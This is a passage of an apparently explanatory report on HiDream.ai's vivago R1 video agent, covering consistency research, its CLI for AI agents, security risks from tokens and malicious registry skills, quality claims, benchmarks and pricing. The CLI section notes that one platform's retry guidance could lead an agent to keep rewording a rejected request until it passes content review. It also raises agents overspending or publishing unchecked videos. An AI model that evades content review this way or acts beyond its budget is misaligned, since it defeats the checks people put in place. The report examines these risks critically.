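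These scores measure how similar the shots look to a neural network. They don't give the share of shots with the right face, and a video in which nothing changes could score well, so human judgments matter more here. For consistency across scenes, judges preferred ViMax to Veo alone in 76% of comparisons and to HoloCine in 63%. On the longer stories, they slightly preferred the look of HoloCine's videos. One story cost about $17.50 and took just under seven minutes.

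*MVAgent* has since reported a higher consistency score on the same stories. The agent records how each shot actually ended, which may differ from the plan, and uses that to write the next request. Training taught the agent to write better requests and left the video model unchanged. This suggests that an agent can improve consistency even when it relies on someone else's video model, which is encouraging for a company like HiDream.ai.

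A²RD does more work on each clip. It stores frames and clips, along with written notes on the characters, layout and camera. For each new clip, it retrieves the relevant material and decides whether to set the final frame in advance or let the action run freely. It then makes and checks the stills, makes and checks the clip, and updates its notes. Do and colleagues compared it with simpler methods and other agents, all using Veo 3.1. Higher scores in the table mean greater consistency.

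| Method | Characters, 1 min | Characters, 3 min | Characters, 5 min | Places, 5 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description only | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Last frame of the previous clip | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| ViMax | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| VideoMemory | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| A²RD | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The scores drop sharply from one-minute to three-minute videos but barely change from three minutes to five, so length alone can't explain the drop. Each one-minute video shows a single continuous scene, while the longer ones move between places and bring characters back after an absence of at least ten clips. These scene changes and absences seem to lower the scores more than the added length does. Some of the drop may not reflect errors, because characters in the longer stories sometimes change clothes on purpose.

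In five-minute videos, the agents ViMax and VideoMemory kept places about as consistent as simple chaining did, and A²RD did only slightly better. The agents had a larger advantage in storytelling, where ViMax scored 0.78 for coherence at that length and chaining scored 0.61.

A²RD also had more attempts at each clip than its rivals. To check whether this explained its lead, the researchers gave VideoMemory the same number of attempts in the one-minute test. VideoMemory's average consistency rose from 0.65 to 0.71, still below A²RD's 0.78. Seven people also rated the one-minute videos without knowing which system had made them. They gave A²RD 4.89 out of 5 for consistent characters, compared with 4.40 for VideoMemory and 3.95 for chaining, though each video showed only a single scene.

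ViMax and A²RD each came first in tests designed by their own teams. ViMax beat every rival on its team's stories, but human raters in the A²RD study rated it slightly below simple chaining overall, largely because its cuts looked abrupt in scenes meant to be continuous. The choice of stories can change the ranking, so a single consistency figure from HiDream.ai would also need caution.

### R1's asset library

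R1's best-documented way of keeping characters and places consistent is its library of saved reference assets. According to HiDream.ai's October announcement, *HiDream.ai Makes vivago R1 Available Globally for End-to-End AI Video Production* (2026), references can help maintain characters, locations, props and voices across shots, and series makers can carry characters and settings into the next episode. "Help maintain" is a weaker and more believable claim than May's "zero character drift".

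The library should be most useful between projects. Without it, a second phone ad would begin with a new designer unless the user found and uploaded the old pictures. It is less clear how well the library handles change. If the designer cuts her hair at the end of the first episode, the saved sheet will still show it long, so the user would be wise to save a new version before starting the second episode.

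Voices are a useful addition, because viewers would notice if the designer sounded like someone else after a cut. There is less research to judge voice consistency by. ViMax doesn't handle audio, and the A²RD scores above cover only pictures and story, but *UnityShots* requires a consistent speaker and generates sound and pictures together.

HiDream.ai also says that R1 plans and schedules long videos to limit changes in characters, style and pacing between shots, as 于 reported in September. That description would fit almost any of the methods above, so it doesn't show whether R1 saves frames from finished clips or checks clips and redoes the bad ones. The May agent needed 40 to 50 minutes to make a one-minute video. That time could have come from many repeated attempts, but slow models or a long queue could explain it equally well.

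Users could test vivago R1's consistency by asking for a story in which the hero leaves a room, stays off screen for two minutes and then returns to the same room, because the research systems had the most trouble with absences and scene changes.

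## What can developers and other AI agents do through the command line?

According to HiDream.ai's October announcement, vivago's CLI can start video generation, process media files and manage production jobs. Developers can run it from scripts, task queues (lists of jobs that software works through automatically) and "compatible" general-purpose AI agents. For example, an online shop could use a script to request a short video for each of its 200 products overnight.

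HiDream.ai did not name any commands or compatible agents and warned that integrations may vary by platform. The CLI appears to have no public manual, so similar tools are the best guide to how it probably works.

### Does the CLI run R1 or only make clips?

It is unclear whether the CLI can start R1's whole process or only generate single clips. According to the announcement, the CLI gives access to "vivago's video creation capabilities", which could mean either, because the platform also offers plain clip generation. The example of a marketing team that plans a campaign elsewhere and leaves the video to vivago sounds more like the whole process.

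If the CLI runs R1, another agent could send the brief and photographs for the phone ad and collect a finished one-minute video. If the CLI only makes clips, that agent would have to do most of what R1 does, including writing the script and storyboard, attaching the right reference assets to eight separate requests, joining the results and adding music.

Some companies' command-line tools can start an agent, and others apparently can't. VidMuse's *Agent 运行示例* shows a command that starts a project from a single sentence asking for a 15-second product video. PixVerse, another AI video platform, has an agent in its app, but no command in its CLI guide starts that agent. So HiDream.ai promoting R1 and the CLI together doesn't show that one controls the other. Until HiDream.ai documents a command that accepts a brief and returns a script or storyboard, it's safer for developers to assume they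 will get only clips.

### Why a text interface suits agents

A language model can write a command directly because commands are text. To use a website, an agent has to look at a picture of the page, find the right button, click it and check what happened. A redesign of the page can make these steps fail.

According to PixVerse's skill for agents, agents are the main users of its CLI. Every command can return JSON, a text format with labeled fields, so an agent can easily find the video's address. Each command also returns a number as an exit code. For example, 0 means success, 3 means the login has expired and 4 means the account is short of credits.

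The main alternative is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Higgsfield's *Creator Hub*, a help page from another video platform, recommends a CLI with skills for coding agents such as Claude Code, and MCP for chat agents such as Claude on the web. One reason is that MCP adds a full description of the tool to the model's input at each call, while the CLI adds very little. Coding agents can also already run typed commands, which many chat applications can't. HiDream.ai's choice of a CLI therefore favors developers over people who work mainly in a chat window.

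### One job from login to download

The nearest documented example is the vivago skill on ClawHub, which is not the R1 CLI. It was published by an individual's account, "harry zhu", and its last changelog entry dates from March 9, 2026, four months before HiDream.ai unveiled R1. But the skill sends its requests to vivago's servers, so it shows how the platform handled jobs from outside programs in spring 2026.

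Suppose an agent uses the skill to make the tram shot for the phone ad. The user first logs in to vivago.ai in a browser and opens a page that displays an access token, a string of characters that lets a program use the account without a password. The user saves the token in a setting that the skill's scripts can read.

The agent then runs a script, giving it the keyframe, a description of the shot and a clip length. The script shrinks the keyframe to at most 1,024 pixels on its longest side and uploads it. A 1080p picture is 1,920 pixels wide, so shrinking it could make small details, such as the sketch on the phone's screen, less clear. Clips last either 5 or 10 seconds, so the 8-second tram shot would have to be trimmed from a 10-second clip.

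Generating a video takes too long for an ordinary web request, so vivago's server issues a task number and the script checks that task at intervals until it ends, a method called polling. Alibaba Cloud's *Kling*, the documentation for a video model that vivago has also offered, gives a typical generation time of 1 to 5 minutes. A task can be pending, processing, completed, failed or rejected. "Rejected" means that it did not pass vivago's content review. When a task is complete, the script saves the results in a folder on the user's computer.

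The skill reports failures, rejections and timeouts as separate errors. An agent can try again after a technical failure. After a rejection, it should show the user the reason, since the same request would probably be rejected again. After a timeout, it should check the old task before submitting a new one, because vivago may still be generating the clip.

PixVerse's CLI uses the same code for failed and rejected jobs, and the guide recommends trying different parameters in either case. That is sensible after a glitch, but after a rejection it could lead an agent to keep rewording a request until it passes content review.

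An R1 job would probably take much longer than a single clip. Alibaba Cloud gives a time of 1 to 5 minutes per clip, so the 30 ten-second clips in a five-minute video would take from half an hour to two and a half hours if R1 made them one after another. Making several at once would be faster, but a useful CLI would still have to let an agent submit a job, disconnect and come back later.

The ClawHub skill could supply many of the parts for a longer video. It can combine several reference pictures into a keyframe and generate a clip between a chosen first and last picture. It offers 181 ready-made effects; its developer tried 44 of them in March, and 40 worked. It has no command for joining clips or adding music across them, so the agent would need other software to finish the video.

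### HiDreamClaw

With the CLI, a customer's own agent runs outside HiDream.ai's servers and calls vivago to make a video. HiDreamClaw, the agent that HiDream.ai launched in March 2026, instead runs on the company's servers, and people talk to it on the vivago website.

The agent runs in the cloud, so beginners don't have to install it. According to *AI Agents Enter the Vertical Scenario Era*, each HiDreamClaw works in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the main business systems. The company also promoted it for reminders, scheduling and replies to customers. A vivago page from April, *AI Visual Creation Platform*, describes HiDreamClaw more narrowly as a video editor that swaps objects or backgrounds, restyles footage and turns animation into realistic video.

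HiDreamClaw came with what the company called "HiDream AIGC Skills". The account that publishes the ClawHub skill also publishes another, *Hidream Aigc*, which gives agents access to Kling, Sora 2 Pro and other models through vivago. The similar names suggest that the account's owner may work with HiDream.ai, but they don't prove it.

### PixVerse and Higgsfield

PixVerse and Higgsfield document their CLIs much better than HiDream.ai does. The table compares them with the unofficial vivago skill.

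| | Vivago skill on ClawHub | PixVerse CLI | Higgsfield CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | user copies a token from the website | user approves access in a browser; lasts 30 days | user runs a login command; no key to copy |
| Output | images, clips, effects | images, clips, voice, music | images, video, audio, 3D, branded ads |
| Waiting | script polls until the task ends | waits up to 5 minutes unless told otherwise | waits if the command includes an instruction to do so |
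| Payment | vivago credits | website credits, subscribers only | same credits and rates as the website |

PixVerse's CLI has the finer controls. It can make up to four versions of a shot from one request, check several jobs at once and show how many more the account can run at the same time. One of its video models accepts up to nine reference images, which would help keep the designer and her phone the same across clips. But the guide's example of a "full video production pipeline" covers much less than R1's process, which runs from script to edit. The example lengthens and sharpens a single clip, then creates a voice-over for the user to add with other software.

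Higgsfield puts more of the work into skills, including one for product photographs and another for keeping the same face across generations. If the login has expired, Higgsfield (2026) instructs the agent to ask the user to log in and wait for confirmation, so a person controls access. If the CLI is missing, the same skill has the agent install it by downloading a script and running it immediately. Developers commonly install tools this way, but it leaves no chance to read the script first.

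CapCut's Dreamina and HeyGen also offer CLIs for AI agents. Higgsfield's skill was available by May and PixVerse's CLI by July, so HiDream.ai was catching up with competitors in October.

### Leaked tokens and private files

Anyone who obtains a vivago token can generate videos at the owner's expense. Following the setup instructions may be the easiest way to leak one. Zhu's *Hidream Aigc* recommends that users give the agent their token and ask it to save the token to a file. The token then stays in the chat history, which the AI service may store. The suggested command also overwrites the file, erasing any other keys in it. Users who run the skill's setup script themselves can keep the token out of the chat.

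The security audit in ClawHub's *Hidream Aigc* identifies another problem. A setting in the skill controls which server it contacts, so anyone who changed it could receive the token and the user's pictures. An automated checker rated this critical, while all 65 antivirus services that examined the skill found it clean. Both results are reasonable, because developers often include such a setting for testing and it does no harm unless someone misuses it. ClawHub advises using a separate token that the owner can cancel. A login that expires, like PixVerse's, also limits how long a thief can use it.

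Files need similar care, because every reference picture goes to vivago's servers. A phone maker might not want an agent to upload photographs of an unannounced model, but an agent with access to a whole folder could easily upload one by mistake.

### Unplanned spending

An agent can order paid work much faster than a person can review it. If the agent asks for four versions of each of the eight shots in the phone ad, it buys 32 clips and uses only eight. If it then decides that the designer's jacket is the wrong color, it may buy 32 more.

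Duplicate orders are harder to notice. If the connection drops after vivago accepts a request but before the task number arrives, the agent has no record of success and may send the request again, paying twice. PixVerse lets the agent attach a unique label to each order so that a repeat doesn't create a second charge. The vivago skill retries automatically after network errors, and its documentation mentions no such protection.

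Prepaid credits limit how much an agent can overspend. When the balance runs out, Zhu's second skill has the agent send the user to the payment page instead of buying more. Vivago's April plans allowed only one to eight jobs at a time, depending on the plan's price, which slows a runaway batch but doesn't cap its total cost. The simplest protection is a separate account with a small balance, plus a rule that the agent must ask before ordering more than a few clips.

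### Videos that nobody checks

On R1's website, a person can correct the script before paying for the video. A program that orders 200 videos overnight skips this step unless the developer adds it. At the 85% usable rate that HiDream.ai reports, around 30 of those videos might not be good enough. One could, for example, show a phone with its hinge on the wrong side.

Some tools can also publish videos without a person's involvement. The French company Revid.ai announced a set of agent tools in *Leading AI Video Generation Platform Revid.ai Launches MCP Server and Command-Line Tool* (2026), including one that posts a video immediately. Its chief executive, Thibault Louis-Lucas, argues that an agent that can't post the video has only shortened a person's to-do list. Agents should still save finished videos as drafts, at least until a company knows how often they go wrong. He is right that posting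 takes time, but watching a one-minute ad takes only a minute, and a false claim about a product can do far more harm than that delay. The reviewer can also add any AI label the law requires.

### Untrusted skills

The code in a skill may run with the same access to files and passwords as the agent that uses it. Criminals have already exploited this on the ClawHub registry. According to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), the registry opened in January with fewer than 2,000 skills, and a campaign called ClawHavoc released 1,184 malicious ones late that month. The attackers used 12 hijacked publisher accounts to spread data-stealing software. Tencent counts 247,000 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency.

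ClawHub introduced security checks in February, and by April it had 50,000 skills. The checks help, but ClawHub (2026) states on one of its audit pages that its ClawScan review does not run the skill, so the review could miss code that turns harmful only later. A skill's popularity is also weak evidence that it is safe, because the security company Silverfort found in March that attackers could manipulate ClawHub's rankings. A familiar publisher's name does not prove that a skill is safe either, because ClawHavoc used hijacked accounts.

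The vivago skill shows no sign of being malicious. Two automated scans rated it harmless, and its code contacts only vivago's addresses. But its listing gives no homepage or source repository, so ClawHub suggests asking the publisher where it came from, reading the code and running it in an isolated environment. The October release may attract imitations that use R1's name. Developers who want the official CLI should get the installation command from vivago.ai, not from a search on a skill registry.

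## How good are R1's videos, and who has checked?

HiDream.ai's main evidence for the quality of R1's videos is its usable rate of 85%, the share of output that it judged good enough to use. The figure comes from internal tests, and 于 pointed out in September that there was no third-party data to compare it with. Two Chinese technology sites have tried R1 and written about it, but there is still no sign that any outside group has tested it systematically. The leaderboard rankings that HiDream.ai advertises are for HiDream-O1-Video-1.0, not R1.

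### The 85% usable rate

HiDream.ai gave the figure when it unveiled R1 in July and repeated it in September, after a summer of internal testing. Either the rate didn't improve over those two months or the company didn't measure it again. HiDream.ai does not appear to have published who judged the output, how much they judged or what "usable" meant.

The result could change a lot depending on how "usable" is defined. Suppose R1 makes the foldable phone ad with the hinge on the wrong side. If "usable" means that the job finished without a technical error, the ad counts as a success. If it means that the user saved the video, the ad may still count, because someone might download it to show a colleague the mistake. The ad fails only if "usable" means that a client would accept it. 智东西's July report points to this last meaning, since it describes R1's output as ready for direct commercial use,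 but that is a sales claim and doesn't define the measure.

It is also unclear whether the 85% refers to clips or finished videos. 智东西 introduces the figure by complaining that older models produce few usable finished videos, which suggests that it refers to finished videos. But the sentence containing the figure mentions only "content", which could equally mean clips.

If 85% of five-minute videos are usable as generated, R1 is very reliable. Each of a video's 30 ten-second clips would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time for 85% of videos to contain no bad clip.

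If the 85% applies to single clips, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all 30 clips in a video succeed the first time is 0.85³⁰, or about 0.8%. Almost every video would therefore need repairs, but only a few. R1 would need about 35 generations on average (30 ÷ 0.85) to get 30 usable clips, and rarely more than 40.

This calculation assumes that R1 can replace one bad clip without redoing the rest, which HiDream.ai has not confirmed. If every failure meant restarting the whole video, a user would need about 131 attempts on average to get one clean video, or more than 3,900 clips. At a clip success rate of 85%, being able to replace single clips would help a user far more than raising the rate by a few points.

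Real failures also tend to cluster. If the reference picture of the phone shows the hinge on the wrong side, every clip that includes the phone may be wrong, while the other clips are fine. Clustering makes the chance of a perfect first run higher than 0.8%, but one mistake can spoil a large part of the video. Even if all 30 clips are good individually, the video can still be bad if the designer's face changes between them.

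The number of videos in the test also matters. If 17 out of 20 were usable, the true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 95%. If 170 out of 200 were usable, the range would be 79% to 89%. A company that has run a large test has good reason to publish its size, so it would be unwise to assume that this one was large.

HiDream.ai's claim that R1 beats the industry average is even harder to interpret. Rhea puts R1 far above the average, but neither Rhea nor 智东西 gives that average. In a fair comparison, R1 and other companies' agents would work from the same briefs, and the same people would judge the results.

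### CHATS

HiDream.ai introduced CHATS, its own framework for evaluating video agents, along with R1's public release in September. The table lists its five dimensions. The questions in it are illustrations, because HiDream.ai doesn't seem to have published the actual questions, test briefs, scoring rules or any scores.

| Dimension | A question it could raise about the phone ad |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the designer have the same face in the studio and at the market? |
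| Understanding of the user's intent | Is this the warm, realistic film that the user asked for? |
| Audiovisual completeness | Does the music last to the end, and is there a click when the phone shuts? |
| Timeline and narrative | Does she sketch the bridge before she shows anyone the sketch? |
| Stability of generation | If R1 makes the ad ten times from the same brief, how many versions are acceptable? |

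The five CHATS dimensions are sensible. Stability is particularly useful because a buyer can't judge it from a showreel, which shows only successes. But HiDream.ai drew up the list from its experience with R1's internal test, so the dimensions may favor the problems it designed R1 to solve. The list also omits waiting time, cost and how easily a user can correct a mistake, which may matter to a customer as much as the story.

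It is unclear whether the 85% is related to CHATS. If a video had to pass on all five dimensions to count as usable, R1 would need to pass each one about 97% of the time to reach 85% overall, again assuming independence. If a good average across the five was enough, a video with a serious fault in one could still count. CHATS is mostly a list of things to look for until HiDream.ai publishes the scoring rules, which anyone else would need to repeat the test.

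### The *Journey to the West* story

HiDream.ai's most ambitious public example is the nearly five-minute *Journey to the West* story from the September event, which has several characters and settings, according to 于. Another film from the event, an inspirational short in a live-action style, is missing from the examples in *HiDream.ai Makes vivago R1 Available Globally for End-to-End AI Video Production*.

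The story is good evidence that someone can use R1 to make a video of almost the advertised maximum length, but weak evidence of how often this works. The public accounts of the film don't include the number of attempts, the number of clips the creator replaced or any editing done in other software. If the 85% applies to clips, the creator almost certainly had to replace a few.

The subject probably made the job easier too. The book's heroes include a monkey, a pig and a monk, who look nothing like each other, and a video model's training data likely contains many pictures of them. Viewers can recognize the Monkey King by his fur and costume even if his face changes a little from shot to shot. The designer in the phone ad is an ordinary woman in ordinary clothes, so similar changes could make her look like somebody else.

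### Hands-on tests

A journalist made a second film on the same theme. On the evening of September 8, APPSO, a channel of the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿), published *实测全球上线的 vivago R1，我用它打造了一部赛博西游记短片* (2026), a hands-on test of the Chinese version of R1. The journalist chose the theme because *后西游记*, a television series made with AI, had just begun on Hunan TV and was drawing large audiences.

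The tester asked for a cyberpunk short set in 2099, in a style that mixed the Buddhist murals at Dunhuang with the film *Blade Runner*. In the story, a network called the Heaven System has rewritten everyone's memories. The last piece of unaltered data, named Wukong after the Monkey King, wakes up in an abandoned data center and has to carry the sacred scriptures across a city and upload them before the system hunts him down.

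In this test, R1 chose its Cinematic Story Director skill without being told to. It wrote a full storyboard and made the key images, then waited for the tester to approve the direction before generating any video, which is the slowest stage. A canvas beside the chat displayed the script, storyboard, clips and main reference assets so that the tester could follow progress and compare results.

Visual consistency impressed APPSO most. The film kept the color contrast the tester had asked for throughout, with cold blue for the city and warm gold for the scriptures. Wukong kept his monk's robe, the golden circuit pattern on his forehead and his amber eyes across many shots. The tester also praised the wide views of the city, since AI video often fails at scenes with that much detail, and considered the result close to a finished concept film.

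These results are encouraging, but they cover the easier parts of consistency. An agent can keep a color scheme steady by repeating it in the request for every clip. A glowing pattern on the forehead makes a character recognizable even when the shape of the face shifts. APPSO's description of the film doesn't mention its length, the waiting time or any shot that needed fixing. A first attempt at such a complicated brief usually has faults, so the tester probably left some out.

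The tester then requested a snack advertisement in which each bite would change the eater's personality, and supplied a photograph of a person, the product's packaging and a logo. The person was to start drained, then become a successful office worker, a hot-blooded swordsman and finally someone enjoying a relaxed day. R1 selected a different skill, Story Ad Director, and again produced a storyboard for approval before making the video.

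This is a harder test of identity than the film, because the clothes and mood change while the face has to stay the same. APPSO found that the person and the packaging kept "fairly good" continuity. That might be enough for a social media post, but a brand would also want to know whether the logo was sharp and every word on the packet was correct, which APPSO didn't discuss.

It is unclear whether HiDream.ai paid for the article or arranged the test. The article appeared on the day of the launch event, gives the web addresses of both versions of the product and repeats the company's description of R1 as the world's first creation agent of unlimited length. These features are common in both sponsored articles and hurried launch coverage. Either way, the tester's account of the steps deserves more weight than the praise.

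R1 also did best with the Cinematic Story Director skill in Rhea's August test, where it made a film inspired by a Turkish knock-off of *Star Wars*. The outside praise for R1's storytelling is therefore based on its strongest skill, and there is very little independent evidence about most of the other 16.

### User reviews

Independent user reviews of R1 are hard to find, even after the October announcement. Product Hunt's *Vivago* page had a rating of 5.0 out of 5 by June, but that came from two reviews of the earlier Video Agent. Even if only half of all users would give a product five stars, there would be a one-in-four chance that its first two reviewers both did.

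This is surprisingly little discussion for a platform that claims more than 70 million users. Some of it may be inside Chinese apps, where search engines don't reach. Most of those users may also have come for vivago's older tools and never tried R1.

### Physion-Arc 1.0

Rhea argued that a product like R1 should be judged by whether others can verify that its planning software achieves something competitors can't. Testing this requires giving several agents the same briefs. Physion Labs, a company founded by two former Amazon AI researchers, did this in Physion-Arc 1.0, a benchmark for video agents that it published on July 15, 2026. The most detailed description of the method comes from invideo (2026), whose agent came first in a later round.

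In the round that invideo entered, seven agents received the same 100 screenplays from an open collection of scripts based on well-known film scenes. For each one, the agent had to plan, generate and assemble a video of about a minute in a single run. People then scored the 700 videos on 16 measures, grouped under narrative coherence, cinematic language and production quality.

Eight of the measures are objective, with fixed scoring rules. Two people answered each question separately, and a third settled any disagreement. One measure, narrative alignment, checks whether the video shows all the events in the script, in the right order, and no others. The videos by invideo's Agent One contained 97.5% of the scripted events, and 98.4% of the events they showed were in the script.

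The other eight measures cover taste, such as pacing, camera work and emotional effect. People compared videos in pairs and chose the better one. Physion Labs turned these choices into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent the strength that best explains its wins and losses. An agent with twice another's strength should win two out of three comparisons between them.

Agent One scored 72.4 out of 100, the average of 82.3 on the objective measures and 62.5 on the preference measures. It did much better at following the script (97.8) than at keeping characters consistent (79.6) or making events follow logically (74.2). These measures aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern fits the research on long video, where keeping a face the same is one of the hardest problems. According to a later press release from invideo (2026), its scores by group were 77.6 for narrative coherence,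 63.5 for cinematic language and 79.2 for production quality.

It led the second-placed agent by 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 5.9, so the true gap could be close to zero. A slightly different set of screenplays might have produced a different winner.

The top-ranked agent changed twice in about a month. The first row of the table comes from traeai's *Runway Agent ranked No. 1 across every dimension*, which summarizes a post by the video company Runway. The last row comes from Frameo (2026), which announces an agent built for short dramas.

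| Round (2026) | Agents | Screenplays or prompts | Winner | Score | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, mid-July | 6 | 30 | Runway Agent | not given | not given |
| Second, late July | 7 | 100 | invideo Agent One | 72.4 | 69.6 |
| Third, August 17 | 8 | 100 | Frameo | 88.7 | 68.7 (invideo) |

Frameo's 20-point lead is much more convincing than invideo's 2.8-point lead. Frameo's margin was so large that Physion Labs suspected a mistake, according to its chief executive, Qin Zhang. The lab ran another round of checks and brought in a fourth expert, who confirmed the result.

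Agent One's score fell from 72.4 to 68.7 between the second and third rounds, though its videos may not have become worse. A preference score depends on the competition, so a strong newcomer lowers the other agents' scores. If Agent One's objective average stayed at 82.3, its preference average must have fallen from 62.5 to about 55. Physion Labs may also have changed the prompts or rescored the videos. Any future score for R1 would depend on its competitors too, so it would mean little without a list of them.

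The benchmark has weaknesses that matter to any company thinking of entering. Its screenplays come from a public collection, so a developer could tune an agent to them in advance, although there is no evidence that anyone did. Most of the publicity comes from the winning companies, and their figures need checking. For example, invideo reports that dropping Agent One's three weakest results would change its average by 2.0 points. But the worst of them scored 46.4, so dropping all three could raise a plain average of 100 results by only about 0.8.

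### What a Physion-Arc score would mean for R1

No vivago agent is known to have taken part. Frameo names five of the eight agents in the August round: its own and those of invideo, Runway, Luma and Kling. The May Video Agent could be among the other three. R1 almost certainly isn't, because HiDream.ai unveiled it three days after the first round and opened it to the public only three weeks after the last round.

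HiDream.ai could ask for R1 to be included in the benchmark. invideo asked for its Agent One to be included and announced the result 12 days after the benchmark first appeared, so a test need not take long. Physion Labs generated Agent One's videos itself, which kept invideo from choosing its best attempts. A similar test of R1 would give buyers their first direct comparison with its rivals and show how much its results vary in quality. Agent One, for example, scored below 50 on only three of its 100 screenplays. Customers would learn more from a count like that than from a usable rate with no definition.

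Even a good score on Physion-Arc would leave much of what HiDream.ai advertises untested. The benchmark's videos last about a minute, while R1's main selling point is five-minute videos, and research systems were much less consistent in their longer videos. The agents also start from a complete screenplay, so the benchmark doesn't test how well R1 turns a one-line idea into a script. Each agent works in a single run, while R1 is meant to improve its videos through conversation. An agent whose first drafts are mediocre but easy to correct might score badly and still be the better tool for a patient user.

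Editing should be tested separately from the quality of the clips, because an agent can have excellent clips and still cut them together badly. *AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 100 tasks from post-production, the work that follows filming. Twenty professionals with an average of six years' experience wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. The best agent scored barely above 30%, far below human experts. That was in May, and newer models would probably do better. The agents were also general-purpose models with editing tools, not specialized products like R1. But the result is a good reason to watch an R1 video all the way through with the sound on.

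## What do R1 videos cost, and how does it compare with rival video agents?

HiDream.ai does not appear to have published a price for R1. Its October announcement, *HiDream.ai Makes vivago R1 Available Globally for End-to-End AI Video Production*, gives no subscription fee, credit rate or rendering time. The best public guide to R1's cost is vivago's price list from April 2026, three months before the company unveiled R1. Vivago may have changed its pricing plans since then, and it may charge for R1 differently than for single clips.

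### The April price list

Vivago sells monthly allowances of credits, which users spend on images and clips. In April, *What is vivago.ai?* listed three paid plans.

| Plan | Monthly price, paid yearly | Monthly price, paid monthly | Credits per month | "Standard videos" per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $7.90 | $9.90 or $12.90 | 1,000 | 100 or 110 |
| Plus | $19.90 | $29.90 or $39.90 | 3,800 | 380 |
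| Pro | $59.90 | $69.90 or $99.90 | 12,000 | 1,200 |

The page lists two conflicting sets of prices for monthly billing, with the higher ones next to the advertised discounts and the lower ones in the FAQ. Paying yearly instead saves 50% on the Plus plan compared with the higher monthly price, but only 33% compared with the lower one.

It is also unclear which plan R1 requires. The closest product on the April list, an "AI Chat Agent" that made videos through conversation, came only with Pro. But when the company launched the Video Agent in May, it offered the first 500 Product Hunt users a free month of Plus to try it, so Plus was probably enough for that agent. Plus and Pro differ by $480 a year.

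### What five minutes of video might cost

A standard video costs 10 credits (3,800 credits cover 380 videos), or just over 5 cents on the Plus plan. The page doesn't give the video's length. If it is 5 seconds, R1's default clip length, a five-minute video would need 60 clips and cost 600 credits, or about $3.14. This is only an illustration, since R1 may use a different model or have its own rate.

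Retakes and keyframes would add little to the total. If 85% of clips were usable and R1 could replace the rest one at a time, the video would take about 71 clips and cost $3.70. A keyframe for each of the 60 shots would add about 31 cents at April's basic rate of one credit per image.

The same video could cost much more if vivago charges for clips that R1 makes but rejects. HiDream.ai has not said whether users pay for these. If they do, and R1 makes six clips for every one it keeps, as the research system A²RD sometimes does, the video could use 3,600 credits, nearly a month's allowance on Plus.

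The choice of video model could make an even bigger difference. Several companies charge for video by the second. IT之家's *FLUX 3 视频 AI 生成模型正式上线* gives the August prices of FLUX 3, from the German company Black Forest Labs. ASCII.jp's *5秒の動画を3秒で出せる 動画生成AI「MiniMax H3」が爆速に進化*, also from August, covers two more models.

Like vivago, the video platform invideo charges in credits. During a sale on November 29, invideo's *Pricing* listed 2,000 credits a month on its own Plus plan. The advertised 60% discount, worth $432 a year, implies a price of $24 a month, or 1.2 cents per credit. invideo's *AI Video Generation Credits & Usage* lists how many credits each model uses. The table converts all these rates into the cost of 300 seconds of footage, assuming no retries.

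| Video model | Price per second | Five minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| vivago "standard video", if 5 seconds long | $0.01 | $3 | *What is vivago.ai?* |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo Standard | $0.02 | $6 | invideo |
| FLUX 3, draft quality | $0.06 | $18 | IT之家 |
| MiniMax H3 Max, half-price sale | $0.08 | $24 | ASCII.jp |
| Veo 3.1, cheapest setting | $0.10 | $29 | invideo |
| FLUX 3, full HD | $0.29 | $87 | IT之家 |
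| Seedance 2.0, with sound | $0.30 | $91 | ASCII.jp |

The most expensive model costs about 30 times as much as vivago's standard video. The standard video probably comes from vivago's own 2.0 model, which has the lowest credit cost, according to the April page. So $3 is probably the low end for R1. If R1 uses a model such as Seedance for every shot, as the May agent reportedly could, five minutes might cost closer to $100 after a few retries.

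Rhea likes not having to choose a video model in R1 and compares it to buying bread without asking where the flour came from. This is convenient, but users still need to know what a video will cost. Invideo shows users the current price before they confirm each generation. A similar display in R1 would matter more than the model's name, particularly for anyone ordering a batch of videos through the CLI.

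The cost per video also understates what an occasional user would pay. The April page lists no way to buy 600 credits alone, so someone who wants one video would have to pay for at least a month, which costs $29.90 to $39.90 on Plus. A studio that used its full allowance every month could make six such videos for $19.90 if it paid for the year in advance.

Even the highest figure in the table is far less than a film crew costs, but a professional production also has to pay people to write, choose and correct material. APPSO reports that the AI-made television series *后西游记* cost about a tenth as much as a live-action drama. That is still a lot of money, and much of it presumably went on staff.

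### How long R1 takes

The best guide to R1's speed is still the May agent, which took 40 to 50 minutes to make a one-minute story. At that rate, five minutes of video would take 3 hours 20 minutes to 4 hours 10 minutes. R1 may well be faster if it generates several clips at once.

Slow rendering matters most when someone asks for changes. If the client for the phone ad objects to the designer's red jacket in the finished version, remaking the four clips that show it might take 20 to 25 minutes at May's speed. If R1 has to remake the whole ad, that would take twice as long. For a five-minute video, the creator could manage only about two full remakes in a working day.

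It is therefore worth checking the storyboard and key images closely before approving them. Creators can also save time by sending all their comments on a finished video together, since each separate request could mean another wait.

Video models have become much faster since May. According to ASCII.jp, the MiniMax H3 model took about two minutes to make a 5-second clip on MiniMax's own site in August. H3 Max, a version that the cloud company fal tuned for speed, took 3.3 seconds with little loss of quality. Sixty clips made one after another would take two hours with H3 and under four minutes with H3 Max. If R1 used a model that fast, most of the remaining wait would come from planning, checking and joining the clips.

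The user's plan may also affect the wait. In April, vivago advertised a queue three times as fast for Plus subscribers and priority treatment for Pro. A reviewer on Pro and a customer on Basic could therefore report very different times for the same video. Anyone considering R1 for regular work could test it cheaply by ordering a one-minute video, asking for a change to one shot, and noting the time and credits each step used.

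### Four rival agents

R1 has many competitors. The four below show how differently companies divide the work between the software and the user.

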